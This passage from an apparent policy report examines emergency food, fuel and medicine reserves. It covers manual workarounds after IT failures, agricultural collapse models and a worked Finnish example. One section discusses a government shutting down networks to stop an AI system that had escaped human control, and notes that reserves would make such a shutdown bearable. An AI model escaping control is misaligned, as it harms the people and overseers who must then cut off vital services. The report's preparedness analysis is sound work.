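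### What the release of a reserve needs

A state that opens a reserve would mostly use the same kinds of warehouses, lorries and shops, and would need at least seven things to work when it releases the goods. The table lists a substitute for each and the evidence that the substitute works.

| Needed at release | Possible substitute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Printed lists and counting by hand | UNFI picked goods with limited systems, but more slowly and with more spoilage |
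| Orders | Telephone, paper forms or a fixed delivery to each shop | UNFI used manual methods for about ten days at reduced volume |
| Payment | Cash, offline cards, an app or written credit | Coop's app worked; its cash was locked in the tills |
| Routing | Paper route lists and drivers who know the rounds | UNFI's lorries kept running, but it has not described how it planned their routes |
| Fuel pumps | Generators and manual valves | Colonial ran small sections by hand; Finland is trying generators at filling stations |
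| Telephones | Radio, messengers or agreed meeting places | None of the three companies reported losing its telephones |
| People with authority | Deputies and orders written in advance | Colonial's employees could stop the pipeline without asking; nobody has shown the same for opening a reserve |

Most of the untested substitutes are cheap. A warehouse can print its stock list every night, and a haulier can keep last month's routes in a folder. The lists go out of date quickly once deliveries change, but a week-old list is still much more useful than no list.

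The amount that reaches people each day cannot exceed the capacity of the slowest step. Suppose warehouse workers can pick 60 percent of normal volume by hand, drivers can deliver 80 percent, and shops can take payment for only 30 percent. People then get 30 percent, and hiring more warehouse workers would not raise that figure. A reserve manager therefore needs an estimate for each step, and the figures for one company or agency are not enough.

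Payment is the only step a government could remove altogether. It could tell shops to hand out basic food, record who received what, and bill the state. Coop had no such promise of repayment in 2021, so opening without a way to charge would have meant giving its goods away. The government would have to make this promise before a crisis, because shopkeepers might not hear of it once the crisis had begun.

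Who has the authority to stop or release supplies also deserves more attention than it gets. At Colonial, anyone from the chief executive to field operators may order work to stop if they think safety is at risk, which is why the pipeline closed so fast. Restarting it took days of checks. Finnish and Swedish reserves have no obvious equivalent to Colonial's rule, since ministers decide on releases.

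Finland practises some of this in its TIETO exercises on the information society, which began in the late 1970s and now take place every second year. More than 180 organisations signed up for the 2026 round, which deals with food supply, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *TIETO26 exercise strengthens cooperation in case of emergencies* (2026). Participants were to train in the spring, then role-play simulated digital and physical disruptions in the autumn. The role-play should show who would call whom and who may make decisions but, like the KETJU26 fuel exercise, not how much a warehouse could send out in a day without software. Technology Industries of Finland's *TIETO26 exercise puts the focus on crisis preparedness in food sector* warns that extensive cyberattacks could at worst leave shop shelves empty.

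### Cash and offline card payments

Normally, a shop's card terminal sends a payment to the customer's bank for approval over a data connection. In an offline payment, the terminal checks the chip and PIN itself, stores the transaction and sends it to the bank once the connection returns. Nobody checks the customer's balance in the meantime, so banks and shops limit the amounts and have to agree on who bears the loss if an account turns out to be empty.

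In 2025 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card companies and retailers on a plan to let people buy food, medicine and fuel this way during a data outage of up to seven days. They set July 2026 as the target date. The plan would be valuable if a cable were cut or a bank's systems failed, but it would not by itself have reopened Coop's shops. The shops' data connections still worked, but the tills could not send the amount due to the card terminals.

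Cash payments can also fail when computer systems do. Sweden requires food shops to accept cash, but this helps only if staff can open the till, know the prices and give change. Swedes use cash for only about one in ten purchases in shops, so customers and shops keep little of it to hand. Cash machines also need electricity and a network connection.

A shop could prepare for a failure of its tills or of card payments with a lockable cash box, a card terminal that works separately from the till, and a printed list of perhaps fifty basic goods at round prices. Customers would lose most of the normal range and queues would be long, but they could still buy bread, milk, potatoes and tinned food. Staff could practise for an hour one quiet evening a year.

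### Finland's TOIMIVA shops

Through a project called TOIMIVA, from the Finnish for a reliable shop network, Finland is trying to keep selected shops and filling stations open during many kinds of disruption. The project began as a joint effort between the National Emergency Supply Agency and grocery shops and later grew to include fuel, according to the agency's *World Economic Forum* (2024).

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency plans a network of about 300 grocery shops and 120 filling stations with back-up power and other equipment, according to its *Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues* (2025). Every customer should have a TOIMIVA shop within 50 kilometres, or 150 in very sparsely populated areas, and a filling station within 150 to 250 kilometres. *Finland creates network of food stores operating in crisis situations* (Azernews, 2025) reports that the agency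 pays for the generators and shop owners cover the additional costs.

Three hundred shops for 5.6 million people is one shop for every 18,700 people. If households average two people and each household sends one person shopping once a week, a shop would get about 1,300 customers a day. A large supermarket could serve that many, but a village shop could not. The shelves would need refilling every day, so the network depends on warehouses and lorries.

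The distances are harder to manage. A car that uses seven litres per 100 kilometres burns seven litres on a round trip to a shop 50 kilometres away. If the nearest working filling station is 250 kilometres away, the round trip takes 35 litres, most of a tank. Most Finns live much closer than this. For those who don't, sending a fuel tanker or a food van to the village would save a lot of diesel.

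The agency is testing the idea in 2026 in Kymenlaakso, a region in south-eastern Finland. It has not committed to a national network, which would depend on funding. In a tender listed by Patterno's *Feasibility Study for the TOIMIVA Concept*, it asks for an outside assessment of whether the model would work nationally and whether other models would work better. At the time of the tender, the agency had chosen the pilot sites and suppliers were still delivering the machines.

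It is sensible to commission an independent study before spending the money, and the study should cover software as well as electricity. Coop's shops closed even though they had power throughout, and a TOIMIVA shop with the same till system and remote supplier would have closed too. The agency has not published what its "other solutions" are, but they may include tills that can work on their own. A useful test would be to disconnect a pilot shop from its chain's central systems for a day, with the power on, and see how much it can sell.

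### A survey of 140 companies

In 2025 interviewers assessed the cyber capabilities of 140 companies that are critical to Finland's security of supply, the largest number so far. The National Emergency Supply Agency reports that these capabilities were no better than in 2022, and calls this regrettable because cybercrime had increased in the meantime. If attackers have become more capable, the companies are less safe than they were in 2022.

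The 140 are less than a tenth of Finland's critical companies, and the average can stay steady while some firms improve and others get worse. The result is still especially worrying for reserves, because these companies run most of the stores, lorries and mills needed to release them. The agency says its assessment also found areas for improvement in logistics.

Colonial Pipeline had spent over $200 million on its computer systems in five years, but its tests still missed the old account that let the attackers in. By the time an employee found the ransom note, the attackers had already copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data. Faster detection might have helped. Finland's emergency supply agency has paid to extend Havaro, a national system for detecting serious breaches, to cloud services. The agency is also adding a digital sector to its network of company pools.

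Planners need to know more than a company's cyber capability, because some attacks will succeed and some systems will fail without any attack. The agency could also ask each company what share of its normal deliveries it could make for a week without its main computer system. The answers might be embarrassing, and companies would want them kept secret, but the agency already handles secret information about stocks.

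### Would a larger failure end as quickly?

Coop, Colonial and UNFI recovered within days or weeks because most of the world around them still worked. Colonial brought in the security firm Mandiant at once and called the FBI. The US Department of Energy gave Colonial a single point of contact, and officials let lorry drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. Coop had hundreds of technicians to send to its shops. UNFI's customers turned to other wholesalers.

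None of this help would be certain if the same failure hit all the companies in a trade, let alone in a general failure of AI systems. A simple formula shows why numbers matter:

repair time in days = sites × technician-days per site / technicians

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that 300 technicians needed six days to repair Coop's 700 shops. If the failure had hit 2,800 shops, four times as many, the same technicians would have needed 24 days. If half of them could not travel or had lost their own tools, the repairs would have taken 48 days, far longer than the week for which Swedish households should have supplies.

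This probably overstates the delay for an ordinary fault, because other chains have their own technicians, but it may understate the delay if all the chains are waiting for the same few specialists to write a repair. Colonial got such specialists within hours. In a failure that hit thousands of companies, somebody would have to decide whom to help first, and a grain warehouse might have to wait behind banks, hospitals and power stations.

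Part of the lost supply in 2021 and 2025 came from choices that suited a short disruption. Colonial halted a pipeline that might have been safe to run. Coop closed stores that still had food because it could not take payment. UNFI took its own systems offline to contain the intruder. If people were going hungry, managers would accept more risk and more losses, and governments could order them to. People might then get food and fuel well before technicians had restored the systems.

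How much of the stock people would get depends on what staff can still do by hand, and companies like Colonial are losing that ability as older employees retire. When a senator asked Blount whether Colonial should be able to run the whole pipeline manually, he said the company would look into it. To keep that ability, a company has to pay to train people for work they may never do, and most of the benefit would go to others, as with spare stocks.

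## What models say about food after a worldwide loss of industry or agriculture

National reserves are meant for temporary crises. Colonial Pipeline could call in specialists, and a country with a bad harvest can usually buy grain abroad. A few researchers have studied what people would eat if the whole world lost its industry or its farms and nobody could send help. In *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) call for a research field on such events and name war, pandemics, volcanoes and AI among the possible causes. Most of the studies below are by researchers linked to ALLFED, a nonprofit that looks for ways to feed people after disasters, or drew on its advice, so they are not fully independent of one another.

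### Harvests without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much wheat, maize, rice and soya farmers could still grow after a worldwide infrastructure loss. These four crops supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. The study assumes that electricity grids fail everywhere, perhaps because of a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks or a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. Many large transformers are custom-made, and manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to deliver one even in normal times.

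Nobody has observed such a failure, so the researchers inferred its effects from differences between farms today. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and fitted a statistical model to each crop's yields. In simplified form:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, losses multiply. If losing fertiliser and losing machinery would each cut the yield by 30 percent, losing both would leave 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of the original yield.

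The researchers then removed the inputs in two phases:

| Input | Phase 1 (first year) | Phase 2 (later years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser and pesticides | about a tenth of normal, from leftover stocks | none |
| Machinery | all of it, running on stored fuel | none |
| Irrigation with powered pumps | none | none |
| Manure | from draft cattle only | from draft cattle only |

Phase 1 is milder because farmers are still using what industry made before it stopped. Farming worldwide uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, and about 147 million tonnes of diesel are in storage above ground, so tractors could run for another year if farmers got most of it. In phase 2, oxen replace the tractors. The model assumes one animal for every five hectares. Their manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while wheat farmers in western Europe commonly spread well over 100 kilograms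 per hectare.

| Crop | Yield loss in phase 1 | Yield loss in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya | 15% | 42% |

The effect of leftover stocks is clearest with soya. It takes nitrogen from the air, so it needs little fertiliser, but its yield depends heavily on machinery and drops sharply once the leftover diesel runs out.

Yields fall most in North America and Oceania, by about 30 percent in phase 1 and 48 percent in phase 2. In Europe and South America they fall by about 25 percent and then 44 percent. The average loss is about 32 percent in Asia and 26 percent in Africa, with little difference between the phases. Parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 percent. Farmers who use the most fertiliser and machinery stand to lose the most, while many African farmers use little of either and already have low yields.

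Weighted by harvested tonnage, the worldwide crop loss is roughly 31 percent in the first year and 44 percent in each later year. The share of normal supply that continues, p in the endurance formula, is therefore 0.69 and then 0.56. If people kept using crops as they do now, they would need reserves equal to 3.7 months of normal use for the first year and another 5.3 months for each later year. Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's food reserves at four to seven months, so the reserves would run out during the second year.

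People could greatly reduce the shortfall by using crops differently. Only about 55 percent of the world's crop calories go directly to people, and most of the rest go to livestock and fuel. If no crops went to livestock or fuel, about 60 percent of today's crop calories would be enough, including some extra to replace the lost meat and milk. The shortfall in phase 2 would then be only 4 percent, or half a month of normal use a year. An earlier study, which assumed that yields would return to preindustrial levels, put the loss at 60 percent, which would leave a shortfall of 20 percent, or 2.4 months a year.

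These are world averages, and they assume that food can be moved from places with a surplus to places without one. They still suggest that ending the use of crops as animal feed would do more to feed people than any stock governments are likely to build. A stock would be most useful for getting people through the first year or two, while farmers learned to work without diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues see phase 1 as the time to build wagons and tools and set up new ways to communicate. The world has plenty of cattle, about 1.4 billion, but very few of those in Europe or North America have ever pulled a plough.

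### What would happen to food imports

The countries that lose the most yield are also the main exporters. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the phase 2 yields to a model of 2022 trade in the same four crops, cutting each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. In the model, most countries lose 20 to 30 percent of their wheat imports, though some in Africa and Europe lose 40 to 60 percent. Most lose 20 to 40 percent of their soya imports.

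The researchers compared this loss of infrastructure with a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that puts 37 million tonnes of sunlight-blocking soot into the atmosphere. The typical country's wheat yield falls by a similar amount in both cases, but the cold after the war affects countries much less evenly. It ruins harvests in Canada, the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and some importers, including Norway, lose as much as 100 percent of their wheat imports. After an infrastructure loss, all exporters have less to sell, but most countries can keep buying from their usual suppliers. If both disasters happened together, many countries would lose 70 to 100 percent of their food imports.

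The rule that exports fall in proportion to harvests is optimistic for importers. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, uses 70 million and sells 30 million. If its harvest falls by 40 percent, in the model it uses 42 million tonnes and sells 18 million. A government trying to keep its own people fed at the old level would need all 60 million tonnes and export nothing.

Jehn and colleagues left out export bans, although they expect many governments to impose them, and they describe their results as the minimum change. They also left out the loss of transport, although ships would run short of fuel. They think the loss of transport could make an infrastructure loss worse than a loss of sunlight. They mention two partial remedies, fitting ships with sails and running engines on wood gas, as Swedish drivers did in the 1940s.

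The size of the reserve that an importing country needs depends mostly on whether trade continues. Take a country that normally grows half its food, loses 44 percent of its own harvest and cuts consumption by a quarter:

| Imports | Share of normal supply that continues (p) | Stock needed per year | How long a three-month food stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by 30 percent | 0.63 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
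| Stop completely | 0.28 | 5.6 months | 6 months |

### Food without farms

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, considers the opposite case, in which every crop in the United States dies overnight and none can grow again, but the factories, power stations and people are unharmed. The question is whether Americans could start making enough food without farms before their stocks ran out. Richards thinks such an extreme disaster is unlikely and uses it to find the limits of what a society could survive. The United States has large food stocks and varied industry, so if it could not manage, probably no country could. The main scenario also rules out foreign trade, fishing and food made from wood.

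The size of the stock depends on the month. Maize and soya make up about 78 percent of the calories in American crops, and farmers harvest both in autumn, so stocks are lowest in September. Richards estimates how long each source would then feed all 332 million Americans at 2,100 kilocalories a day:

| Source | Days of food in September |
|---|---|
| Stored crops | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and other animal products | 24 |
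| Livestock slaughtered before it starves | 44 |
| Total | 685 |

That is about 22 months. In December, after the harvest, stored crops alone would last almost 70 months. Both figures assume that people eat the maize and soya now used for animal feed, fuel and exports, and that consumers cut their waste from about 33 percent of food to 13 percent. If fish and wood were available, extra fishing and sugar made from wood could add about four months.

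Most ways of making food without farms would need more energy or chemicals than the United States produces. Growing enough crops under lamps would take about seven times the country's present electricity supply, and growing them in high-tech greenhouses would take 125 percent of it. Factories can make fat from coal or gas, as Germany did during the Second World War, but American producers would first have to find a new source of glycerol, which they now get from crops.

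The most promising food is single-cell protein made from bacteria that live on methane, the main part of natural gas. Companies already grow these bacteria in steel tanks and sell them as animal feed. Workers feed gas and mineral nutrients into the tanks, separate the bacteria from the liquid, and heat and dry them. The product needs extra processing before people can eat it.

Feeding the whole country this way would take about 73 million tonnes of bacteria a year. Producing them would use 16 percent of American natural gas production and 6 percent of the electricity. It would require more than 700 plants, each producing 100,000 tonnes a year, at a total cost of about $530 billion, or 1.9 percent of national income. The bacteria contain too much protein and appear to lack omega-3 fats, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

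### Building the plants in time

Time is a bigger problem than gas or money. Synonym Bio, a company that helps plan and finance such plants, used delivery times from equipment makers to draw up a construction schedule for Richards. The last column of the table below compares each version with the 22 months of food in September.

| Schedule | Months to full production | Months without enough food |
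|---|---|---|
| First plant of its kind, normal pace | almost 50 | about 28 |
| Later plant, normal pace | 42 | 20 |
| First plant of its kind, accelerated | 28.8 | about 7 |
| Later plant, accelerated | 22.4 | less than 1 |

Richards concludes that the country could probably make the equipment and build the plants in time, but with little room for error. This seems optimistic for a disaster in September. The accelerated schedules assume that builders work around the clock and cut construction time by two thirds, that suppliers deliver faster and that engineers do less testing. Richards admits having no strong justification for these assumptions. The easier changes, such as skipping permits, shortening negotiations and starting production faster, save only about five months.

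The best schedule also assumes that engineers have already built a similar plant. In a sudden disaster, hundreds of teams would start at once, and none could wait to learn from the others. Richards therefore recommends designing and testing such plants in advance.

Some equipment could be a serious bottleneck. The plants would need spray dryers worth 16 times what American manufacturers sell in a year, and industrial chillers worth more than 60 times annual American sales. Richards points out that one Ford parts factory made 50,000 ventilators within five months in 2020, and that car makers quickly learned to build warplanes in the 1940s. These examples show that factories can change products fast, but they are weaker evidence that 700 complicated chemical plants could all start working within two years.

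A larger food stock would be a cheap way to gain time. To cover the seven-month gap, the country would need about 45 million tonnes of extra maize, roughly 12 percent of one American maize harvest. This would cost about $8 billion at $180 a tonne, plus storage. Covering the 28-month gap would take about 190 million tonnes, or half a harvest. If the disaster struck in December, the existing stock would cover all four schedules.

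Most other countries would have far less time. Using the UN food agency's figures for stocks just before harvest, when each crop is at its lowest point, Richards estimates that stored food would last four months in India, six in Brazil, nine in Russia and 20 in China. The American figure on the same basis is 18 months.

Finland's food stocks would last an estimated 29.5 months, far longer than the nine months covered by its emergency grain reserve. That estimate includes ordinary commercial stocks and assumes that people eat the animal feed. Finland could also, in theory, feed itself on wood sugar and fungi using 16 percent of its present timber harvest. But Richards distrusts many of the stock figures because UN and American estimates for the same product in the same country sometimes differ more than tenfold.

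### Opposite assumptions

| | Moersdorf and colleagues | Richards |
|---|---|---|
| Area | the world | the United States |
| Crops | still grow, with few or no industrial inputs | all die at once |
| Electricity and factories | mostly stop | work normally |
| Transport | enough to distribute food and leftover inputs | works normally |
| Foreign trade | largely stops | stops completely |
| Food comes from | farms with hand tools and draft animals | stocks, then factories |
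| Main difficulty | lower harvests every year | building plants before stocks run out |

Both studies assume that people cooperate remarkably well. In Richards's scenario, Americans switch overnight to strict rationing and stop feeding maize to pigs. Richards acknowledges that this would take time, but assumes that two things left out of the estimate roughly offset the delay: the food in people's homes, and the body fat that would let many Americans eat less than 2,100 kilocalories a day for a while.

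The stock figures suggest that this reply holds only if the delay is short. American crop stocks normally fall from almost 70 months of rations in December to about 21 in September, because livestock, fuel plants, foreign customers and American consumers together use more than five months of rations every month. If rationing and the ban on other uses came two months late, about half of the September stock would be gone. Richards estimates that the average adult's spare body fat could replace a little over 100 days of food, which would make up for only about three weeks of delay.

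In Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, an outside commentator on the yield study makes a similar point about farmers. "Agriculture is not a command-and-control sector," he says, because farm households respond to economic incentives. He also rejects organic farming as the solution. Moersdorf and colleagues had suggested it as one of several ways to depend less on industrial inputs, but they also note that it may need more land to produce the same amount of food.

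Neither calculation includes a breakdown of society. Richards thinks one is possible even if the country has the technical means to feed everyone. Moersdorf and colleagues warn of unrest and export bans, and recommend that governments prepare emergency plans and international agreements beforehand. The yield estimates still assume that farmers can get tools, animals and some transport.

The yield estimates are uncertain. The model predicts that rice harvests would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, an implausible result that the researchers suspect comes from poor data. The model also leaves out seed and farmers' skills. Most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. Moersdorf and colleagues reply that the broad pattern, in which the most industrial farms lose the most, is reliable, but they agree that true losses would probably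 be larger than their estimates. A cautious planner should therefore take the earlier figure of 60 percent seriously.

### If industry and agriculture both failed

People live on harvests in the study of infrastructure loss and on what factories make in the study of agricultural loss, so the results are of little use for judging how people would fare in a world that had lost both.

Richards considers that case in an appendix. A few groups might gain control of a gas well and a power station. Each of the 31 largest American wells produces enough gas to grow food for about a million people. But important parts of a power station last only two to five years, and replacements take 8 to 18 months to arrive even when the factories that make them are working. A standby generator that ran all the time would wear out in one to three and a half years. The bacteria also need magnesium, which the United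 States mines at a single site in Utah.

In September, the average American grain store outside farms holds enough calories to feed 1,000 survivors for more than 20 years, if the grain keeps that long and nobody else takes it. Afterwards they might fish, if any fish remained, or grow mushrooms on dead wood. One person would need 5 to 10 tonnes of wood a year to live on oyster mushrooms, and 30 percent of the trials in one study of growing mushrooms on wood produced none.

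## Could reserves outlast a failed AI-run economy?

If the AI systems that ran an economy stopped, its fields, mills, tankers and power stations would remain, so people would start with far more than after a worldwide loss of industry or agriculture. How well they coped would depend on whether enough of them could still work the fields and run the machinery, and whether the reserves lasted while others learned.

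### How automated supply is today

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that people still guided most economic activity at the start of 2025 and had delegated only a few choices to automated systems, such as algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics.

Physical automation has gone further. American farmers use satellite guidance to steer tractors on more than half of the land planted with maize and soya, and Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. But these tractors usually have a driver in the cab who can take the wheel. For freight and fuel, the software incidents are better evidence than counts of machines. In 2025 UNFI's deliveries were still worth roughly four fifths of normal over the 20 days before its core systems returned, while Colonial in 2021 could run only small sections of its pipeline by hand.

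Nearly every way of producing heat in Finland needs electricity, according to the Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston päätös huoltovarmuuden tavoitteista* (2024), which sets the country's supply targets. The Government expects energy, telecommunications and transport to depend on one another even more as vehicles become autonomous. Topi Manner, who chairs the council that advises the National Emergency Supply Agency, writes in its review for 2025 that virtually all activities rely increasingly on networks, automation and data platforms, though the review gives no figure for this.

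All this is far from an AI-run economy, in which tractors might have no cabs and hauliers no dispatchers. No government seems to have published a plan for the failure of such an economy, though secret plans may cover it. The Finnish decision tells planners to take account of AI and robotics but contains no scenario in which they fail. It also says that nobody can prepare for every risk, and that stocks and similar measures cannot control every serious disruption.

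Published models cover parts of the problem. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated harvests without industry, Richards studied factories without farms, and a 2026 model discussed below deals with the skills people lose when they delegate work to AI. Nobody seems to have combined these to estimate how long people could eat after an AI failure.

### The case for reserves

Reserves could be useful even if an AI-run economy never fails by accident, because a government might have to shut down power or data networks on purpose to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that the population can get through it. Resilient supplies of food, medicine and power would therefore reduce the danger from AI indirectly, by making a shutdown bearable.

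Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after catastrophes, but says no state has acted on their findings. The public also can't tell whether American plans would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Cold countries would be especially vulnerable to losing gas in midwinter.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same difficulty inside a single organisation. Its managers may have the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system, yet be unable to in practice because they have no other way to work. Switching off would be easier if the organisation had independent fallback systems, staff who had kept their expertise, and tested procedures for the changeover.

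The claim that no state has acted is a little too strong, because Finland, Sweden and Norway store grain in case of war or trade disruption, and people could eat the same grain after a deliberate shutdown. But Gruetzemacher's argument implies that these stocks would have to be usable while the power or the networks were off, which is a hard standard to meet. Nine months of grain would offer little reassurance if the only list of the warehouses were on a server that was about to be shut down.

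A deliberate shutdown has one advantage over a sudden failure. With a few days' notice, officials could print the lists, fill the tanks and tell patients to collect their medicines. They might even wait until after the harvest, though the emergency may not allow it.

### The case against

Reserves help only if conditions improve before they run out. In most past crises, the improvement came from abroad, when a port reopened or a neighbouring country sent help. After an AI failure, neighbouring countries might be unable to help. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that relied on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics. Because a handful of companies control the leading models, whole sectors may come to depend on similar or identical systems and fail together.

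The risk of an AI-run economy failing depends on how companies use AI models. If a haulier could switch between unrelated systems, a fault in one would do little harm. But companies tend to buy whatever works best, and a second system that nobody has tested is a weak safeguard. If people stopped trusting AI in general, switching to another model would not help either.

The more serious objection is that nobody may be left who can restart production. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a job, students avoid it and employers stop paying for training, so the skills become scarce before the machines arrive. A firm that keeps people in charge anyway risks losing business to competitors that don't.

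No reserve could solve their extreme case. AI systems keep the economy running, but people earn so little that markets stop maintaining the supply chains people need, and the economy has become too complex for anyone to understand or regulate. Nothing has broken down, so there is no repair to wait for. Stored grain could feed people for nine months, but they would then face the same problem unless they had used the time to regain control of land, energy and factories.

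*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters a good deal for reserves because a large failure would interrupt that progress. If the failure came early, many people would still remember how to do the work.

### How much skill people lose

The direct evidence on lost skills is thin and comes mostly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, relies on a single study that measured doctors' skills when they worked without AI again. In that study, doctors in Poland used an AI system to find growths in the bowel, and their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared periods before and after doctors started using the AI, so other changes may have contributed.

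A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and in 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss.

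In both countries the doctors still steered the instrument and looked at the screen, while the AI only marked suspicious spots, so neither study can show what happens when AI does the whole job for ten years. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research on airline pilots that comes a little closer. The pilots kept their manual flying skills but got worse at the mental tasks that the autopilot had taken over. If supply followed the same pattern, lorry drivers would still be able to drive, but few people would be able to plan 200 deliveries on paper.

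Other recent papers argue that the loss of human skills would outlast the AI. According to *AI Debris* (2026), organisations often assume that human abilities will return when they remove an AI system, but they may then lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own judgement. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says that operators who only supervise lose the awareness they need to step in during a failure. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) compares this to taking on debt, because companies save money now and later lose the ability to keep complex systems running. These arguments from the history of automation are plausible, but none of the three papers measures how well a warehouse or a mill would cope.

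### How fast people could relearn

Park and colleagues turn the argument into a model. Let H be human skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of the work that people delegate to AI:

change in H = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The first part is learning, which happens only on the work people still do and is faster when they already know something. The second part is forgetting. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and the 0.01 stands for the small amount people can learn from scratch. People delegate more when AI is better than they are.

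In simulations, people kept over 80 percent of their skill as long as AI ability stayed below 0.80 on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. They kept 16 percent when it reached 0.90, and less than 5 percent at 0.95. The researchers conclude that such a loss is nearly irreversible, because recovering from zero skill takes about a hundred times the basic learning time.

For a complete AI failure, their own equation gives a much more hopeful answer. If there is no AI to delegate to, D is 0 and everyone has to practise. Learning starts slowly but speeds up as skill grows, like compound interest. Solving the equation for the time it takes to reach half of full skill from a starting level H₀ gives:

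time = [0.02 − ln((H₀ + 0.01) / (1 − H₀))] / (1.01 × α)

The table assumes a basic learning time of six months. That is a guess, since nobody has measured it for millers or dispatchers.

| Skill left when the AI stops | Months to regain half of full skill |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 20% | 8 |

The researchers' rule of thumb would put the first row at 50 years. A different learning time would make the figures in all three rows rise or fall together, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the number of months in each. A workforce that had kept a fifth of its skill would recover more than three times as fast as one that had kept none.

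The model is a rough guide at best. The researchers set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single observation. Their largest test links falling school mathematics scores to the spread of the internet, which is a weak basis for predicting how a fuel depot would fare. The equation also assumes that learners have tools, teachers and enough to eat, some of which a reserve could supply.

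### A worked example: Finland

Finland's published figures allow a rough calculation of what would run out, and when. It rests on these assumptions:

1. All AI systems fail on the first day of a month, and no imports or foreign help arrive.
2. The stocks are full, and officials can release them as fast as people need them.
3. Fuel lasts five months if the official figure, which is based on needs in a crisis, already assumes halved use, and ten months if it doesn't.
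4. The grain reserve holds nine months of normal human consumption, and no animals eat from it. The official minimum is six.
5. Patients use medicines at the normal rate.
6. Farmers sow bread grain in May and harvest it in August, and the mills have it on 1 September.
7. Farmers, fuel depots and mills need two, six or twelve months to learn to work without AI. They must be ready by 1 May to sow, or by 1 August if the crop is already in the ground.

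| Stock | Months until it runs out |
|---|---|
| Medicines for asthma, epilepsy and psychiatric illness; blood thinners | 3 |
| Fuel, if the official figure already assumes reduced use | 5 |
| Grain, if bread has to supply half of people's food energy | about 5 |
| Insulin, heart medicines, strong painkillers | 6 |
| Grain at normal consumption | 9 |
| Fuel, if halving use doubles its life | 10 |
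| Antibiotics and infusion solutions | 10 |

Medicine runs out first, at least for some patients. Doctors could stretch the insulin to about a year by reserving it for people with type 1 diabetes, but they couldn't stretch most epilepsy drugs in a similar way. The shorter figure for grain assumes that Finns normally eat about as much grain as Swedes do.

The fuel figure may be slightly too high. According to the IEA's *Compulsory Stockholding of Imported Fuels*, Finnish importers must store two months of average net imports, and the government's decision lets them keep up to 30 percent of their compulsory oil stocks abroad. If Finland couldn't access the oil held abroad, it could lose reserves equal to up to 18 days of net imports.

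Grain reserves have to last until the next harvest. The table below shows how many months that is, depending on when the AI fails and how long people need to restore manual production.

| AI fails on | Two months to restore | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 April | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 June | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| 1 September | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The nine-month reserve is enough in only two of the twelve cases. Grain has a limited sowing season, so a short delay can postpone the harvest by a whole year. If the systems failed on 1 January and farmers were ready by 1 May, people would wait eight months for new grain. If farmers were ready three weeks later, the wait could be 20 months, although in practice a late sowing might still save part of the crop. If the systems failed in April, even a quick recovery would come too late for sowing.

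The fuel has to last as long as the grain. In the January case with a quick recovery, five months of fuel would run out at the end of May. Farmers would have diesel to sow the crop but none to harvest it. Finns also need the most heat in January, so the stock might not last until sowing. With ten months of fuel, farmers could harvest and dry the crop.

The government could prevent this by setting aside a relatively small amount of farm fuel on the first day. If bread had to supply half of the food energy of 5.6 million people, they would need about 900,000 tonnes of grain a year. Growing that much would take 300,000 hectares at a cautious yield of 3 tonnes per hectare. Field work would use roughly 27 million litres of diesel and drying another 7 million. Finland normally burns around 7 million litres of diesel a day, so the bread harvest needs about five days' worth. The same land would also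 need 60,000 tonnes of seed. The Finnish Government's decision requires a stock of seed, but the fuel users it names do not include farms.

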